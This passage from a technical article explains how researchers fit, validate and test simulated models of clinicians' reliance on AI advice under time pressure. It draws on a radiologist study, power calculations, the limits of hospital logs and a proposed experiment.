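For each case, the researcher needs the clinician's first judgement, the advice, the clinician's action, the response time, the workload at that moment and a trusted answer. It helps to record the time before and after the advice appears separately, and to log whether the clinician opened or enlarged the image. If the clinician defers the case, the researcher should keep tracking it until someone decides it.

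The clinician's first judgement, made before seeing the AI's advice, lets researchers tell whether the advice changed anything. It also lets them work out how well an ideal decision maker would do by combining that judgement with the AI's prediction. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses this as a benchmark for real decisions.

Asking clinicians to judge a case before they see the AI's advice can change how they use that advice. Li, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Decoding AI's Nudge*, cite evidence that people who must think first may overrely on advice less but also neglect good advice more. A simulated clinician fitted to such data could rely on advice less than clinicians do in a hospital where it appears at once. Researchers can instead collect the first judgements weeks earlier, if they also show some cases without advice in the later session to measure how much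 opinions change between sessions.

### Fitting the policy

Maximum likelihood picks the policy settings that make what real clinicians did as probable as possible. In symbols, it finds the settings θ with the highest

log L(θ) = Σ log P(aᵢ, tᵢ | xᵢ, θ)

where aᵢ is the action in case i, tᵢ is the response time and xᵢ is the situation, including the advice and the workload. If the policy gave a confirmation an 80% chance and the clinician confirmed, that case adds log 0.8, or −0.22. If it gave an override a 10% chance and she overrode, the case adds −2.30. The method therefore punishes confident mistakes heavily. For policies that don't predict times, tᵢ drops out, and with it the evidence that separated the two clinicians above.

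*Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (2023) applies the same principle to people deciding whether to do a task themselves or delegate it to an AI. Its model uses the history of each person's delegation choices and the AI results they saw. A clinician who has just caught an AI error may check the next case more closely even when her queue is long, so a time-pressure policy may need that history too.

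Bayesian methods start from a range of plausible settings and narrow it as data come in. They are useful when each clinician makes few decisions. Suppose a group overrides 15% of advice on average and one member overrides 6 of 20 recommendations, or 30%. If the researcher gives the group's average the weight of 20 decisions, the estimate for her is (3 + 6)/40, or 22.5%. The estimate moves closer to 30% if she keeps overriding at that rate.

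### Can the fit find settings that are already known?

Before recruiting anyone, a researcher should simulate decisions using known settings, fit the model to those decisions, and check that the fit recovers the settings. This check, called parameter recovery, can reveal that a study would fail no matter how many clinicians took part.

Take the time-cost policy with only two actions and add a term for trust:

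log-odds of overriding = β(D − λ·Δt − τ)

Here D is how much better overriding looks for the patient, Δt is how many more minutes it takes than confirming, λ is the value of a minute, τ is the clinician's extra trust in the AI, and β is how reliably the clinician picks the better action. Suppose overriding always takes 1.5 minutes longer. A rushed clinician with λ = 1 and τ = 0 then makes the same choices as an unhurried one with λ = 0 and τ = 1.5, so even a million decisions could not distinguish them. In a recovery check, the fit would return almost any λ, with a τ that offsets it.

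Varying Δt or the workload can distinguish a rushed clinician from a trusting one. On a second screen, where overriding is 1.5 minutes quicker, the rushed clinician becomes more likely to override while the trusting one remains reluctant. The researcher can then repeat the check with the number of decisions the study can collect, because estimates from 50 decisions may have huge errors even when the settings are recoverable in principle.

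Rival models need a similar check. If a researcher generates data from a mixture-of-strategies model but model comparison repeatedly favours a falling-threshold model, the planned experiment can't distinguish the two models.

### Predicting what the fit has not seen

A model with more settings will usually fit the data better, even if the extra settings only capture noise. To correct for this, researchers can penalise each extra setting, or fit the models to part of the data and score them on the rest with the same log-probabilities. The comparison should include a simple baseline, such as each clinician's average confirmation rate, because a policy that can't beat it shows nothing useful about time pressure.

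Researchers should test the simulation on whole clinicians and whole cases left out of the data used to build it, because a hospital will use it for staff and patients not in that data. Leaving out random decisions instead makes the test easy, because the remaining decisions already show that a particular clinician tends to trust AI advice or that a particular slide is hard.

A time limit is the most informative thing to hold out when testing a time-pressure policy. Suppose researchers test clinicians at 20, 60 and 120 seconds per case. A model with a separate confirmation rate for each limit will fit all three perfectly, but it can't predict what happens at a fourth. A policy with one value of λ can be fitted to the decisions at 60 and 120 seconds, and its prediction for 20 seconds can then be checked against what the clinicians did.

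### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

The largest set of clinicians' decisions used to fit such a model comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 past patients. They saw each X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history, with an AI model's probabilities of disease, or with both. They gave their own probability for each condition and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

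Agarwal and colleagues used three designs because each has a different weakness.

| | Radiologists | Readings each | How they met the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First design | 159 | 60 | Different patients in each condition |
| Second design | 33 | 240 | The same 60 patients in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart |
| Third design | 35 | 100 | The same 50 patients, first without AI and then with it |

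The first design doesn't show how one radiologist changes her mind about one patient. In the second, she might remember the AI's earlier answer, although her reports moved towards the AI's prediction only when it was on the screen in that session. In the third, seeing a patient twice could itself change her decision.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists when both were measured against the average opinion of five specialists. When the radiologists could see the AI's predictions, their probability estimates were 18% closer to the AI's but no more accurate on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI gave a condition a probability near zero and fell when it gave an intermediate probability.

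To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who combines evidence by the rules of probability (a Bayesian):

log-odds after seeing the AI = b × (strength of the AI's evidence) + d × (log-odds before)

The strength of the evidence is the logarithm of how much more likely the AI's output is if the condition is present than if it is absent. A Bayesian gives full weight to both the AI's evidence (b = 1) and her own prior estimate (d = 1). The fitted weights for the radiologists were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 30%, and the AI's output is nine times as likely if the patient has it. If the AI's evidence is new to her, she should move to 79%. With the fitted weights, she moves only to 46%.

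Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, and use "automation bias" only when b is greater than d. The term usually also covers failing to search for evidence, so their result doesn't show that radiologists are safe from overreliance.

The second departure is that radiologists treated the AI's prediction as fresh evidence even though both had looked at the same X-ray. This helps explain why the AI sometimes made radiologists worse. Underweighting alone can't, since a small step in the right direction still helps. Suppose a condition is rare, and the AI gives it a 30% chance because of a faint shadow. A radiologist who has already seen the shadow should perhaps be reassured that the AI's figure is only 30%. Instead she counts the shadow again and becomes more worried. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their probabilities, whereas a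 Bayesian would have lowered them.

This is a good example of model comparison because the rival models predict a different direction, not just a slightly different rate. The selected model also fit much better, scoring 3.25 on a formal measure of misfit, compared with 29 and 32 for its two rivals.

But the best of three models can still predict poorly. In cases where AI should help according to the theory, the radiologists' average error fell by 9.5 percentage points, but the selected model predicted a fall of only 1.8. A rival model without double counting came closer, predicting 14.3. In cases where AI should do harm, the error rose by 4.2 points, and the selected model predicted 2.3. A simulated radiologist with the selected model's weights would react in the right direction but too weakly. Agarwal and colleagues also did not preregister this part of the analysis, so they could have chosen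 the models after seeing the data.

The estimates also depend on the method. In an earlier version of the paper, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) reported b = 0.29 and d = 1.10. Both versions fit the model to 11,420 assessments, and the 47 radiologists who joined later were all in the first design, which the model doesn't use. So d fell by 0.22 because the researchers changed the statistical procedure, even though its standard error was only 0.01 in each version. In both versions b is much smaller than d, but a simulation that uses these estimates should try a wider range of values than the standard errors imply.

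The radiologists had no time limits. In the earlier version, AI predictions added 6.75 seconds to an average of 158 seconds, or about 4%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 12 seconds. Most participants were paid per patient, which gave them a reason to be quick, but nobody varied the rate to test whether it affected b. The model also assumes that a radiologist learns as much from the X-ray with AI as without it. This excludes rational inattention, as acknowledged in the 2023 version. A hurried radiologist might look less closely once she has the AI's answer, so changing only b may be the wrong way to simulate her.

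### Models fitted to laypeople

Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022) point out in *AI-Assisted Decision-making* that researchers usually ask people for an independent decision before showing them the AI's advice, which is not how people use AI in practice. Their cognitive model infers a person's hidden strategy for relying on the AI.

A much simpler calculation gives the idea. Let c be the share of people who would give the AI's wrong answer without seeing it, and s the share who give it when they can see it. If a fraction r of people adopt whatever the AI shows and the rest decide as they would have alone, then s = r + (1 − r)c, which rearranges to

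r = (s − c)/(1 − c)

In the simulated consultations in Madrid, physicians' first diagnoses matched the AI's wrong suggestion 57% of the time when they could see it and 40% when they couldn't. That gives r = 0.17/0.60, or 28%, though the study is uncertain enough that r could be anywhere from zero to about 60%. The calculation requires decisions on comparable cases made without advice, but these don't have to come from the same person just before the advice appears.

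Li, Lu and Yin wanted one model to cover different forms of assistance, such as advice shown immediately or after a first answer. They treat each form as a nudge that changes how much weight people give to different pieces of information. They report that the model predicted real people's decisions better than several alternatives, even with little training data. That would be valuable for studying clinicians, who are expensive to recruit. They also point out that a black-box predictor can be adapted to any form of assistance but doesn't explain why people respond as they do. A simulation needs that explanation to predict decisions with a screen or a deadline that no one has tested.

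Other models differ on what drives reliance. *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* notes that earlier research often treats reliance as a weighing of costs and benefits, and focuses on trust instead. *Mix and Match* replaces the average person with a mixture of types, which gives a natural way to predict someone new. Suppose 60% of clinicians are careful and follow wrong advice 30% of the time, while 40% are trusting and follow it 80% of the time. If a new clinician follows the first three pieces of wrong advice she sees, the chance that she is the trusting type rises from 40% to 93%:

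0.4 × 0.8³ / (0.4 × 0.8³ + 0.6 × 0.3³) = 0.93

These models explain reliance by confidence, trust, the form of the advice or the type of person, so they don't supply a value for time pressure. Some experiments come closer. Trueblood and colleagues fitted a diffusion model to pathologists' decisions under two time limits, but with a red dot in place of an AI. In 2025, van Maanen and colleagues fitted one to laypeople's responses to medical advice, but compared AI advice with human advice instead of varying the deadline. The 2026 analysis of the tumour-cell experiment estimates weights for AI advice with and without a countdown, but doesn't model response times or deferral. Rosbach and colleagues shared that experiment's data and analysis code, so researchers could already compare rival policies on its 560 assisted estimates.

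### How many decisions does a test need?

If a countdown raised negative consultations from 7% to 10% of decisions, a hospital would want to know. The number of decisions needed in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.07 × 0.93 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.03² ≈ 1,350

The tumour-cell experiment had 280 per condition. By the same formula, it had an 80% chance of detecting a rise only if the rate doubled, from 7% to about 14%.

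The formula treats every decision as independent. But decisions by the same clinician resemble each other, because some clinicians are easier to mislead, so 20 decisions from one person tell us less than one decision each from 20 people. If each clinician makes m decisions and ρ is the correlation between two decisions by the same person, the researcher has to multiply n by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose that half of the clinicians work with a countdown and half without, that each makes 20 decisions, and that ρ is 0.05. The multiplier is 1.95, so each condition needs about 2,640 decisions, or 132 clinicians. With 100 decisions each, each condition would still need 81 clinicians, and it would need at least about 68 however many decisions each clinician made.

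Having every clinician work under both conditions is far more efficient, because a clinician's general readiness to follow advice affects both rates equally. If the countdown affected everyone in the same way, about 65 clinicians with 20 decisions in each condition would be enough. But some will respond to pressure more than others, which raises the number again. Difficult cases cause the same problem as gullible clinicians, since everyone may get the same few slides wrong. Agarwal and colleagues allowed for both problems when calculating their margins of error.

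Researchers can also reduce the number of decisions they need by choosing more cases where a negative consultation is possible, which requires the first judgement to be right and the advice to be wrong. If a quarter of the decisions are eligible in this way, overall rates of 7% and 10% become 28% and 40% of the eligible decisions. Detecting that difference takes about 240 eligible decisions per condition, so each condition needs 960 decisions in total instead of 1,350. Including more wrong advice would reduce the total further, but clinicians who notice that the AI keeps failing will stop trusting it.

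### What hospital logs leave out

Hospital logs are a free source of thousands of real decisions, but fitting a simulated clinician's policy to them can give badly wrong settings. If a log doesn't record what the clinician thought before seeing the AI's advice, a confirmation could mean that the advice persuaded her or that she already agreed. If the hospital ran the AI silently before showing its advice to clinicians, it can use decisions from that period to estimate how often they would have agreed anyway.

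The correct answer is also often unknown, and whether it becomes known depends on the clinician's decision. Economists call this the selective labels problem. Agarwal and colleagues relied on a panel of specialists partly because follow-up tests depend on what the radiologist suspected. Suppose an AI raises 100 alerts and 20 of those patients are ill. A clinician confirms the alerts for 10 of the ill patients and 10 of the healthy ones, and the hospital tests only those 20. Its records show that the AI was right half of the time, and they contain no wrong overrides because the patients whose alerts she overrode were not tested. If she misses five more ill patients on a busier day, the records show 5 correct alerts out of 15 tested. The AI appears to have got worse, and the records still contain no wrong overrides.

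Clinicians also dismiss alerts without reading them. Suppose a clinician dismisses 400 of 1,000 alerts in under a second, reads the other 600 and overrides 150 of those. Her log shows an override rate of 55%, and a policy fitted to it would represent someone who distrusts the AI, although she rejects only a quarter of the advice she reads. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* assumes that people look at the recommendation before they decide, and says that it is hard to make sense of reliance otherwise. Removing very fast responses from the log helps, but it misses alerts that someone leaves open for five minutes without looking at them.

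Workload isn't random either, so the fitted effect of time pressure will include the effects of whatever else changes on a busy evening. Logs are more useful for choosing simulation settings that don't involve judgement, such as how quickly patients arrive and how long each button takes. They can also be used later to test a policy fitted in an experiment. If the policy can't reproduce the rise and fall of overrides over a real week, it is missing something, although a good match would be much weaker evidence that the policy is right.

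### A study that could prove a policy wrong

The time-cost policy predicts that time pressure makes clinicians more likely to choose whichever action is quickest on the screen. Researchers could test this by asking radiologists to judge whether a chest X-ray shows a particular condition, with an AI's yes-or-no answer shown beside it. In one version of the screen, confirming the AI's answer takes a single click and overriding it requires a short written reason. The other version swaps these requirements. Both versions have a "set aside" button that moves the X-ray to the end of the batch.

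Eighty radiologists would first read 120 X-rays without AI or a time limit. At least two weeks later, they would read the same X-rays in four batches of 30, with two batches on each screen. In each batch, 24 X-rays would come with AI advice. The other 6 would come without it, to measure how far opinions drift under the same pressure. The advice would include real AI errors on 6 of the 24, and the radiologists would know roughly how often the AI is wrong.

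On each screen, 56 of the radiologists would have 60 minutes for one batch and 20 minutes for the other. They would lose the fee for any X-ray they didn't finish. A time limit for the whole batch is closer to working through a queue than a countdown for each case would be. The other 24 radiologists would read a different set of X-rays, with 12 minutes for every batch, and the researchers would not use their results to fit the simulated clinician.

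Suppose radiologists confirm 75% of the advice on both screens when they have an hour. If pressure has a moderate effect (0.5 on the log-odds scale, or half of β for the last policy), three rival policies predict the following rates for the 20-minute batches.

| What pressure does | Confirming is quicker | Overriding is quicker |
|---|---|---|
| Makes time more valuable | 83% | 65% |
| Makes people trust the AI more | 83% | 83% |
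| Makes choices more erratic | 63% | 63% |

An experiment with only the first screen could not separate the first two policies. If both screens are used, the time-cost policy predicts a gap of about 19 points between them under time pressure, and the other policies predict none. With 1,344 decisions in each combination of screen and time budget, the margin of error on the change in that gap would be about 5 points if decisions were independent. Even a margin twice as large would be small enough to tell the policies apart. The 56 radiologists would also make 2,688 decisions at each time budget, twice the number needed to detect a rise in negative consultations from 7% to 10%.

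The study is large but feasible. Each radiologist would complete 240 readings, the same number as each of the 33 radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' second design. At the $7.50 to $13 per patient they paid, 19,200 readings would cost between $144,000 and $250,000. Three of the 31 participants in the tumour-cell experiment dropped out between its two rounds, so it would be wise to recruit about 90 radiologists to end up with the 80 needed.

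The researchers should publish the policy, its fitted settings and its predictions for the 12-minute group before they look at that group's decisions. If the 20-minute budget raised confirmation by about the same amount on both screens, the time-cost policy would be wrong for every value of λ. It would also fail if the increase differed between screens as predicted, but the policy predicted the 12-minute group's choices and response times no better than a model that ignores the time budget. In that case, time pressure would favour the quickest action, but the formula for how strongly it does so would not apply to a busier clinic.
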